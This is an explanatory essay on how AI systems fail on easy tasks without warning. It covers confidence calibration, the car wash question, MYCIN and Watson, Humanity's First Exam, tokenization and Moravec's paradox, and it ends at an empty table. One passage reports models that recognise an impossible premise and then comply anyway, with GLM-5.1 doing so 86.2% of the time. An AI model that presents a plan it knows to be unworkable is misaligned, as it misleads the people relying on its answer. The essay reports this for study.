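# Why AI systems fail outside their competence without noticing, on tasks people find easy

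## What does it mean for an AI system to pass its limits without noticing?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's competence is the range of inputs and tasks on which it is reliably right. It is often hard to tell from outside where that range ends. Systems that solve olympiad mathematics still get some everyday questions wrong, and their wrong answers tend to be as fluent and assured as their right ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), describes systems that perform extremely well "until, often unexpectedly, they don't." In the 1980s, critics called medical programs "brittle" for a similar fault. The newer term "jagged intelligence" refers to abilities that are far more uneven than a person's.

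In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a study of the question. This is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the same question to 53 models. On a single try, 42 of them chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 never were. The models that recommended walking explained that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel and benefits the environment, which would be relevant if the errand didn't require the car.

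Accounts of AI systems failing without noticing usually mix three claims: that the task is easy for people, that the system's performance breaks down, and that the system gives no warning. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The evidence that people find these questions easy is a little weaker than the jokes suggested. The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5% chose driving. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that trained raters scored 96.5% on 100 similar questions, but they kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed, which pushes the figure up.

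Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on trips ranging from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For a trip to a coffee shop, the models' preference for walking correctly faded as the distance grew. For the car wash, where driving is right at every distance, the preference followed nearly the same curve, shifted toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The models were applying a rule that works for the coffee shop to a case where it fails. The six models that got the original question wrong switched to driving only at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh was right at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It got the car wash right because its preference for walking was weak everywhere, even for a coffee shop 10 meters away.

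The same measurements contain almost no warning of the failure. With the car wash 100 meters away, the six failing models favored "walk" over "drive" by average odds of between about 9 to 1 and about a million to 1, so anyone checking those probabilities for signs of trouble would mostly have been reassured.

Chatbots now answer the original car wash question correctly because developers' training data includes it, as researcher Marina Danilevsky explains in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*. Models continued to fail on similar questions. When Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026 on whether to walk or drive across the street for new tires, the average model correctly chose driving 46% of the time.

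None of the three claims implies the others. A system can fail without warning on tasks that almost nobody finds easy. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 expert-level questions, appeared in early 2025, leading models got fewer than 10% right while expressing high certainty, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. A system can also give no warning when its accuracy declines gradually. Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that neural networks often lose accuracy this way as inputs move away from what they learned on. And a system can fail an easy question while clearly marking its answer as a guess, as IBM's Watson did on television in 2011.

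### What a system learns from, and what changes in use

AI systems have limits to their competence because of how they learn. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. To train a language model, developers give it a stretch of text with the next word missing. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the optimizer, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers repeat this over web pages, books and transcripts. In post-training, among other things, people pick the better of several replies, and developers train the model further on those choices. An image classifier learns by the same sort of correction, but it takes in pixels and outputs a label, such as a dog's breed.

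The training distribution is the pattern of which inputs occur in the training data, how often they occur, and what their right answers are. Training improves the network's performance on inputs that follow this pattern. Whether it also improves performance on other inputs depends on what the network happened to learn.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, writes this as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer. Two different kinds of change satisfy this inequality. The inputs can change while their relation to the right answers stays the same, as when a speech recognizer receives the same words spoken in a noisy room. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, as when an election changes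 the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" A check for unusual inputs could detect the noise but would miss the changed answer. Whether a shift harms the system's performance depends on which features changed and whether the system relied on them.

The car wash question fits this scheme awkwardly. Every word in it is common, so it hardly looks out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the training data. It is unusual because a short distance, which favors walking in nearly every other question of this form, is irrelevant to the answer here.

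*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, set two separate goals for a system on a new distribution: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly. The agenda's example is a speech recognizer trained only on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its mistakes. This combination causes the practical harm, because a classifier can send a case to a doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis is low, but will not do so when it is highly confident in a wrong one.

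### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and abstention

A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of language models in 16 African languages and English, measures confidence in three ways: the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option, the percentage it states in words, and the share of ten sampled answers that agree.

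An AI system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

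Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its accuracy. AUROC instead compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. All 2,100 pairs are ties, so the system's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Its reported confidence can't help a user tell which 30 answers are wrong.

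System B reports 99% confidence in each of its 70 right answers and 90% in each of its 30 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 1. Yet its average confidence is 96.3% against an accuracy of 70%, and its expected calibration error is 27.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from the wrong answers. A user who believed the reported confidences would trust every answer, while one who had checked B against known answers would learn to discard those below 95%, leaving the 70 correct ones.

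B's fault is therefore much easier to fix than A's. Recalibration replaces each reported confidence with a more accurate one, for instance by changing B's 90% to something near zero. But as Grimbly notes, any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so no such adjustment can fix A.

A real system can have both faults at once. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in a task with images. The model was right on 53% of them, but its average confidence was 97%. Recalibration lowered the average confidence to 53%, matching the accuracy, but the AUROC barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.62. The model's confidence was therefore still a poor guide to which decisions were wrong.

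Good average calibration can also hide a failure on one narrow kind of input. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that sort requests into categories. One multilingual model had an expected calibration error of 4.5 points over all Portuguese requests and 31.2 points on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate this measure, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the case to someone else. It is the main practical use of confidence, and it depends on discrimination, the system's ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an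 AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and developers have an obvious commercial reason to dislike losing that many correct answers.

As accuracy falls, a model's confidence can also become worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On translations of the same exam questions, Grimbly's seven models had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty rather than language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched the African-language level, English AUROC fell almost to the African-language level too.

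### MYCIN and Watson

The complaint that AI programs do not recognize their limits predates the dominance of machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, called them brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually don't recognize their own limitations." His definition makes the failure to recognize limits part of brittleness. Lohn later defined a brittle system more narrowly, as one that works well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. The narrower definition is more useful because a system can meet it and still give notice when it breaks.

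McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. Physicians answered its questions about symptoms, test results and suspected organisms, and it matched the answers against its rules to recommend antibiotics. In its intended use, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but did not represent illness or death.

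If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was over. McCarthy explained in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic works, and this loss is likely to kill the patient. MYCIN did not predict what would happen to a patient under its treatment. It attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but its advice could be fatal even when a diagnosis of cholera was entirely certain.

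MYCIN could detect some of its limits. If a physician entered a bacterium that was missing from its database, it replied "unrecognized response", a crude but usable warning. But it could not detect when a problem described in words it recognized fell outside its rules.

Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, had a much better signal. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, it ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, and its confidence rose as more of them independently reached the same answer. It did not press the buzzer when its confidence was below a set level, so declining to answer was a normal part of how it played.

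In the last round of the first match the category was U.S. cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport has the name of a World War II hero and whose second largest has that of a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago. Watson's was "What is Toronto?????" The technology writer Stephen Baker, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019) quotes, put its confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On an ordinary clue it would have stayed out, but the final round obliges every contestant to answer, and the five question marks were how it displayed its doubt. (Its small bet of $947 is not further evidence of doubt about Toronto. Contestants bet before they see the clue, as IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* explains.)

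Watson's mistake came from a distribution shift. IBM's engineers had found that Watson got more answers right when it did not use the category to restrict them, because so many *Jeopardy!* categories are puns. Categories in the final round are never jokes, according to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*. The policy was right on average but wrong in that round. In engineering terms, Watson's answer of Toronto was still a better failure than MYCIN's cholera advice, although the audience laughed at it.

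### What "unaware" means

For its users' purposes, a system is unaware of its limits when its output carries no usable signal of unreliability. "Unaware" here assumes nothing about whether the system is conscious. A signal is usable if a person or another program could act on it, for example by checking some answers and accepting others. A model that hedges every answer equally gives no usable signal, as Yona and colleagues point out, because the hedges do not show which answers to doubt.

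An AI system can give no warning of an error because nothing inside it separates its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it has this information but the information doesn't affect its answer. Yona and colleagues treat a model as internally uncertain about an answer if it would be likely to give a conflicting one when asked again. They argue that developers could get models to express that uncertainty faithfully even if the models still can't tell all truths from errors. Mistakes that a model repeats every time would still go unflagged.

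A model can mention the fact that should decide its answer and still answer wrongly. In one run of the car wash test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior with 1,145 requests that bury an impossible premise among numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Even when the Chinese model GLM-5.1 explicitly recognized the problem, it went along with the request 86.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. A careful reader may catch the objection in such an answer, but a program that extracts only the plan will miss it.

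## Which tasks that people find easy do AI systems still get wrong?

Most of the easy questions that the best AI models still get wrong involve looking at a picture. The main evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 elementary questions that Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026. Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer a question and close variants of it correctly every time.

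### How the exam works

Kelly and colleagues assembled 500 trial questions, starting with failures people had shared on X and Reddit after new models came out, then drawing on public lists of failures and school-level reasoning tests. They grouped the questions under 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or rearranging symbols by a rule. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one ability. A seed had to be easy to explain, answerable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong.

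In May and June 2026, the team also put each candidate question four times to each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept a candidate only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, which left 321 seed questions. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family consists of one seed and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

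One of the public questions shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A model has to divide the sign into its five words, find the third letter of each, and read that letter's color rather than its neighbor's. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Another question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The model must leave out the mugs at the back and count the others by the absence of steam.

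The exam's scores differ in how many tries a model gets and how many must succeed. If a model's tries are independent and each has the same chance p of being right, its chance of at least one right answer in four is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and its chance of four right answers is p⁴. The last column of this table shows the results for p = 90%.

| Measure | What earns credit | Score if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
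| pass@1 | A right answer on a single try | 90% |
| pass@4 | At least one right answer in four tries | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | Four right answers in four tries | 66% |
| family pass@4 | Solving the family at least once in repeated tries | nearly 100% |
| family pass^4 | Four right answers on each of the four questions, 16 in all | 19% |

The team sampled each question six times, with no web search or code. The usual way to calculate a pass^4 score from six answers is to take all 15 possible sets of four and find the share with no wrong answers. If one of the six answers is wrong, five of the 15 sets have no wrong answers, so the score for that question falls by two thirds.

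### What the models got wrong

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of the 18 models, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and scoring 92.4% on the stricter family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The models' family pass@4 scores were nearly the same. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top five all reached 100% and the top twelve scored at least 99.3%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model.

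Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a small number of families. If every answer had carried the same independent 2.2% risk of error, Astra would have got every answer right in only about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Even in the families where it made mistakes, most of its answers were right. Those families made up at least 7.6% of the total, and 2.2% of all answers were wrong, so on average no more than about 29% of the answers in those families can have been wrong.

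Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers on the exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Part of the reason is that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. But those questions produced at least 73% of the errors, so a question with an image drew a wrong answer about twice as often as a text-only question.

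Letting the models reason for longer before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is roughly what you would expect if a model misreads the picture and then reasons from the misreading.

Thirteen families of text questions test whether a model can follow restrictive instructions, which require it to suppress what it would naturally write. Eight test whether it can manipulate symbols strictly by rule while ignoring what they mean. Three families cover ordinary arithmetic and two cover cause and effect, which is too few to say much about how reliable models are at either.

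### How people did, and what the scores can't tell

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The top five models scored higher on the comparable measure, even though the exam is about things people find easy. If anything, the human average is too high, because a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters got it right.

There is no matching human score for family pass^4, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right. As a rough guide, someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 21% of families. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes also cluster. But the standard is demanding for anyone, and it would be a mistake to compare a model's 80% with an assumed human score of 100%. The exam is good evidence that leading models get simple questions wrong, but not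 that they do so more often than people.

The scores also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept a candidate question as a seed only if the panel of models got it wrong at least once in 20 answers. A question that each model gets right 95% of the time has about a 64% chance of being kept, while one that each gets right 99.9% of the time has about a 2% chance. The exam therefore leaves out most of the easy questions that models nearly always get right, though these presumably make up most of the easy questions that people ask.

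Astra's 92.4% means that it failed roughly one in thirteen families of questions, each built from a seed that some model had already got wrong and each giving Astra 16 chances to go wrong. Press coverage has tended to miss this. Rojas takes the figure to mean that the best model still gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong, and offers it to readers who might use a chatbot to check a tax calculation. Rojas also points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. This is correct, since at 97% accuracy per step, a chain of 23 independent steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds, but this exam can't show whether ordinary steps go wrong that often.

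The selection of questions may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five models on the panel came from Google and Anthropic, so questions that are hard for those companies' models were more likely to be included. If newer models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this would favor OpenAI, whose models took the first two places, though the effect could be small. It is safer to compare the scores of a single company's models, or of one model over time.

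### Missing abilities and inconsistent ones

A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to answer it, or may be able to answer it but not do so reliably. Asking again helps to tell these apart. The difference matters when a user asks a question several times and accepts the majority answer. With five attempts at a question that has two possible answers, this raises accuracy from 80% to 94% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but lowers it from 20% to 6% for a model that is right 20% of the time. Disagreement among the answers is also a warning that something is wrong.

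The top models' failures on Humanity's First Exam seem to come mostly from inconsistency. The models solved every family of questions at least once, and Astra was right more than half the time even in the families where it made mistakes. Asking these questions several times would catch many of the errors, but it would cost several times as much.

A different visual test shows failures of the other kind. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, presents questions about what people take in from a scene without deliberate effort. Elorian made the questions with Scale AI, a firm that supplies data for training and testing models. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave the same wrong answers to three of them on all three attempts. In the first, the picture shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white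 books would fit. The existing gaps have enough room for them, but the models answered that there was too little space. In the second, horses are pulling plows, and the question is whether certain chains are bearing the weight. The models answered that the chains hang slack, although they are taut. In the third, people stand around a small aircraft with its access panels open. The open panels show that the people are crew preparing the aircraft, but the models identified them as visitors.

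Nine identical wrong answers from three companies' models are hard to explain by chance. But these are showcase examples, and each model had only three attempts. A model with a 20% chance of being right would still fail three times in a row about half the time. At least one of the official answers is also disputable. When asked from which side of a landscape painting a traveler with two dogs had entered, the models said the lower left, while the official answer is the bottom edge. Many people might accept both.

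Wunderlich's car wash test gives stronger evidence because it gave each model ten tries. Of the 53 models, 33 failed every time and 15 were right only sometimes. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would fail all ten tries only about 11% of the time, so most of the 33 probably had little or no chance of getting the question right as asked.

It is unclear whether those 33 models lacked an ability. A model that mentions the deciding fact and then ignores it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, has the relevant knowledge, but a stronger habit outweighs it. A correct answer can also be misleading. One model in Li and colleagues' study was right only because its preference for walking was weak everywhere. Repeating a question measures how reliably a model answers it correctly, but finding out why requires changing the question, as Li and colleagues did when they varied the distance.

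There is also no sharp line between the two kinds of failure. Among Li and colleagues' failing models, the preference for walking ranged from odds of 9 to 1 up to a million to 1. A model that sampled its answer at 9 to 1 would say "drive" at least once in four tries about 34% of the time, so pass@4 would sometimes give it credit. At a million to 1, it would practically never do so. An ability that looks missing after four tries may appear after forty, but it is of little use to someone who has to ask that many times.

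AI systems are also inconsistent on hard questions. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of 161 tasks, most of which would be hard for a layperson, that require reading scientific images. The firm ran every task three times and gave the models tools for running code and inspecting the images. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the top scorers stood out by solving them repeatedly.

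More inspection did not guarantee success on these images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show how more inspection would affect either one, but it is consistent with the small gains from extra reasoning on the visual questions of Humanity's First Exam.

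### Failures that newer models have overcome

Some of the best-known examples are out of date. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but current ones get it right. They also now answer the original car wash question correctly because their training data includes it, but they still get a similar question about new tires wrong.

Kelly and colleagues tried to guard against this kind of repair. They keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers can't train on them. The variants in each family of questions also make it harder for a model to score well by learning one answer. Until December 15, 2026, they are running a public competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The winning entries should help keep the exam difficult as models improve. They will also renew its selection effect, since each will be chosen because a model failed it.

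## Why are some tasks easy for people and hard for machines?

The best-known explanation is that people misjudge which tasks are easy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The central claim that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines has held up well. Moravec's evolutionary explanation for it is less useful for current systems. Most of their failures on easy tasks fit two simpler explanations, gaps in the training data and the form in which the input reaches the model.

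### Moravec's argument

Moravec laid out his reasoning more fully in *The Universal Robot*, an essay from the early 1990s:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection made the brain very efficient at both.
2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is still not very good at it in absolute terms.
3. A task feels easy when the brain is well organized for it. The feeling of effort therefore tells us little about how much computation the task needs.
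4. A computer inherits none of this organization. It needs enormous computation to see and move, and much less to reason, so reasoning is easier to automate.

Moravec also estimated how much computation the brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion. This rough figure is ten times the one in his earlier essay, and it assumes that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina.

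Computers are far better than people at arithmetic. In 1989 a computer took a few months to calculate pi to more than a billion decimal places. William Shanks, who held the record for unaided calculation, had spent several years on 707 digits, and his result was wrong after the 527th. Moravec judged the average computer of his day to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

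Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Moravec expected general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, running on a billion operations per second. An ordinary phone now exceeds that speed, but general-purpose household robots have not arrived. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, a common AI chip. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks.

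Evolution could have supplied those algorithms, but the human genome is too small to store the skills themselves. Erdil estimates that the genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections hold roughly 100 terabytes. On this view, natural selection shaped the brain's layout and how it learns, and each person learns the skills.

Erdil also adds to Moravec's account the condition that a skill must be valuable for survival or reproduction, as well as old, before evolution will optimize it heavily. He uses this to explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do, even though basic communication is an old skill. He argues that communicating well gains an animal little when the rest of its species communicates badly. The condition lets the theory account for communication but also makes the theory harder to refute. Nobody can directly measure how much selection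 a skill has undergone, so a defender can always say that a skill machines learned early had undergone little.

### Skills that people can't describe

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, reached a similar conclusion by trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert set out to build one that could stack children's blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. The work took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs, according to *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Even keeping the robot from taking blocks out of a tower to build it higher was a problem.

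Minsky's explanation was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." People become conscious of a mental process mainly when it runs into trouble, so they are more aware of simple processes that work badly than of complex ones that work well. Minsky concluded that people can't trust their offhand judgments about which mental tasks are simple. His argument doesn't depend on evolution, because it also applies to reading, which is far too recent for natural selection to have perfected. Practiced readers are no more aware of how they read than of how they walk.

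The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." You can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why some jobs are hard to automate. A programmer can't write the rules for a skill that nobody can explain.

That was a serious obstacle for hand-written programs, but a much smaller one for systems that learn from examples. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, learned to judge positions without anyone giving it rules for doing so. Polanyi's observation still matters for language models because knowledge that people can't state is also missing from the text these models learn from.

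### Knowledge that nobody writes down

People mostly write what they think their readers don't already know. Few readers need to be told that a car must be present to be washed, so text about car washes rarely mentions it. A model trained on such text can learn the shortcut of recommending walking for short trips, but not its exceptions, such as taking a car to be washed.

Developers train language models on far more words than a child encounters, but text records little of a child's experience of pushing, dropping and spilling things. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models are trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

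Common sense also takes many more kinds of knowledge than expertise does, though less of each kind. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of his book, Minsky compared two early programs with a child building a house of blocks. One program, from 1956, solved hard logic problems, and the other, from 1961, solved college calculus problems. Neither contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them similar to one another. The child has to know about shape, color, space, time, support and balance.

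Because of this variety, a system that learns from data has many separate gaps, and filling one may do little to fill the others. This matches the car wash case, where learning the answer did not help with the similar question about new tires.

### How tokens hide letters

The form of the input can make a task hard even when the knowledge is simple. The standard example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models used to get wrong. A person sees the letters, but a language model doesn't receive them because a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often, so common words and word parts become single tokens.

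With "strawberry", the process goes like this:

1. The tokenizer cuts the word up, typically into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), though tokenizers differ.
2. It replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of learned values for that number. The number itself contains no spelling.
3. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two. It must then add these up to get three.
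4. If it has learned "berry" as having only one r, it will answer two, which was the usual wrong answer.

*CUTE* (2024) points out that models can only infer how words are spelled from their training text. Listing a word's letters first makes counting them easier because each letter then appears separately in the model's own output. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT gave the correct count when the user asked it to list the letters first.

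Models that read text as tokens can still spell, though. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), two small models wrote out the letters of single tokens. LLaMA3-8B was correct 94% of the time and Amber-6.7B 59%. Both made more mistakes toward the end of a token.

The evidence that tokens cause models to miscount letters is weaker than commonly believed. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about the letters in a large set of words. Counting how many times a letter occurs, as in the "strawberry" question, was the easiest task, with 77% of answers right on average. The models found the position of a letter's last occurrence only 32% of the time. For counting, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05) and a moderate one with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more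 for finding a letter's position. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, with a correlation of about −0.25.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested this more directly by feeding words to models one letter at a time. The models counted no better, and sometimes worse. This is evidence that tokens aren't the only cause, but models trained on ordinary text have rarely seen words in that form, so the test also introduces a distribution shift.

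Extra training helps even without a change to the tokenizer. In *StringLLM* (2024), three models gained 39 to 57 percentage points on text-manipulation tasks after training on examples of them. But the models answered by writing short programs, so some of the gain may reflect better programming rather than better spelling. Lacking information about letters also seems to hurt models on other tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to each token's learned values, which improved models of several sizes on standard tests, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

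The most likely explanation combines two causes. Tokenization hides the letters in a word from a model, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token as a separate fact. People seldom write these facts down because their readers can see the letters.

### How images lose detail

Pictures go through a similar step. In many models, a separate network called an encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers for the language model to use. Developers often shrink large pictures first to save computation. If a photo 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 800, a gap of four pixels becomes less than one, and the model can't recover it by reasoning afterward.

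An encoder can also discard detail that survives the shrinking, because it keeps what its training rewarded. Many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, and the caption "coffee mugs on a table" is equally correct however many of the mugs are steaming. Lost detail would explain why longer reasoning helped so little with the visual questions on Humanity's First Exam, though this is an inference, since companies publish little about the encoders in their leading models. One test is to crop and enlarge the relevant part of a picture and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the detail was probably missing the first time.

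On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, people got 90.1% right and the best model got 50.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The model errors are more likely to come from trouble converting the hands' angles into a time, or from a shortage of training pictures that give the time shown, than from shrinking the image, since clock hands are usually large enough to stay visible.

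### Is the paradox real?

Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox properly. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

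The whole pattern could come from looking only at tasks where people and machines differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Human difficulty would then be a good guide to machine difficulty, since the two match on 80% of tasks. But anyone who looked only at the other 200 would find that every task easy for people was hard for machines, and every task hard for people was easy for machines.

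I don't think the objection refutes the weaker claim that matters for using these systems. Even in this invented sample, 100 tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, and people can't identify those tasks by how much effort they seem to take.

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. The early reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains with fixed rules, and reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that progress depends more on whether a system can get quick, accurate feedback. Chess programs get this feedback as soon as a game ends, but there is no similarly quick and accurate way to grade millions of legal arguments.

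Several old perceptual skills were also fairly easy to automate. By 1992 Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon program, could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, using a vocabulary of several thousand words. By Moravec's figures, it ran on about 115 million instructions per second, roughly a millionth of his estimate for the brain. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, and phones have recognized their owners' faces for years. Moravec's theory gave little indication of which perceptual skills would come first, though he could reply that he predicted delay rather than impossibility.

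### What the explanations predict about robots

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it fits | What it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
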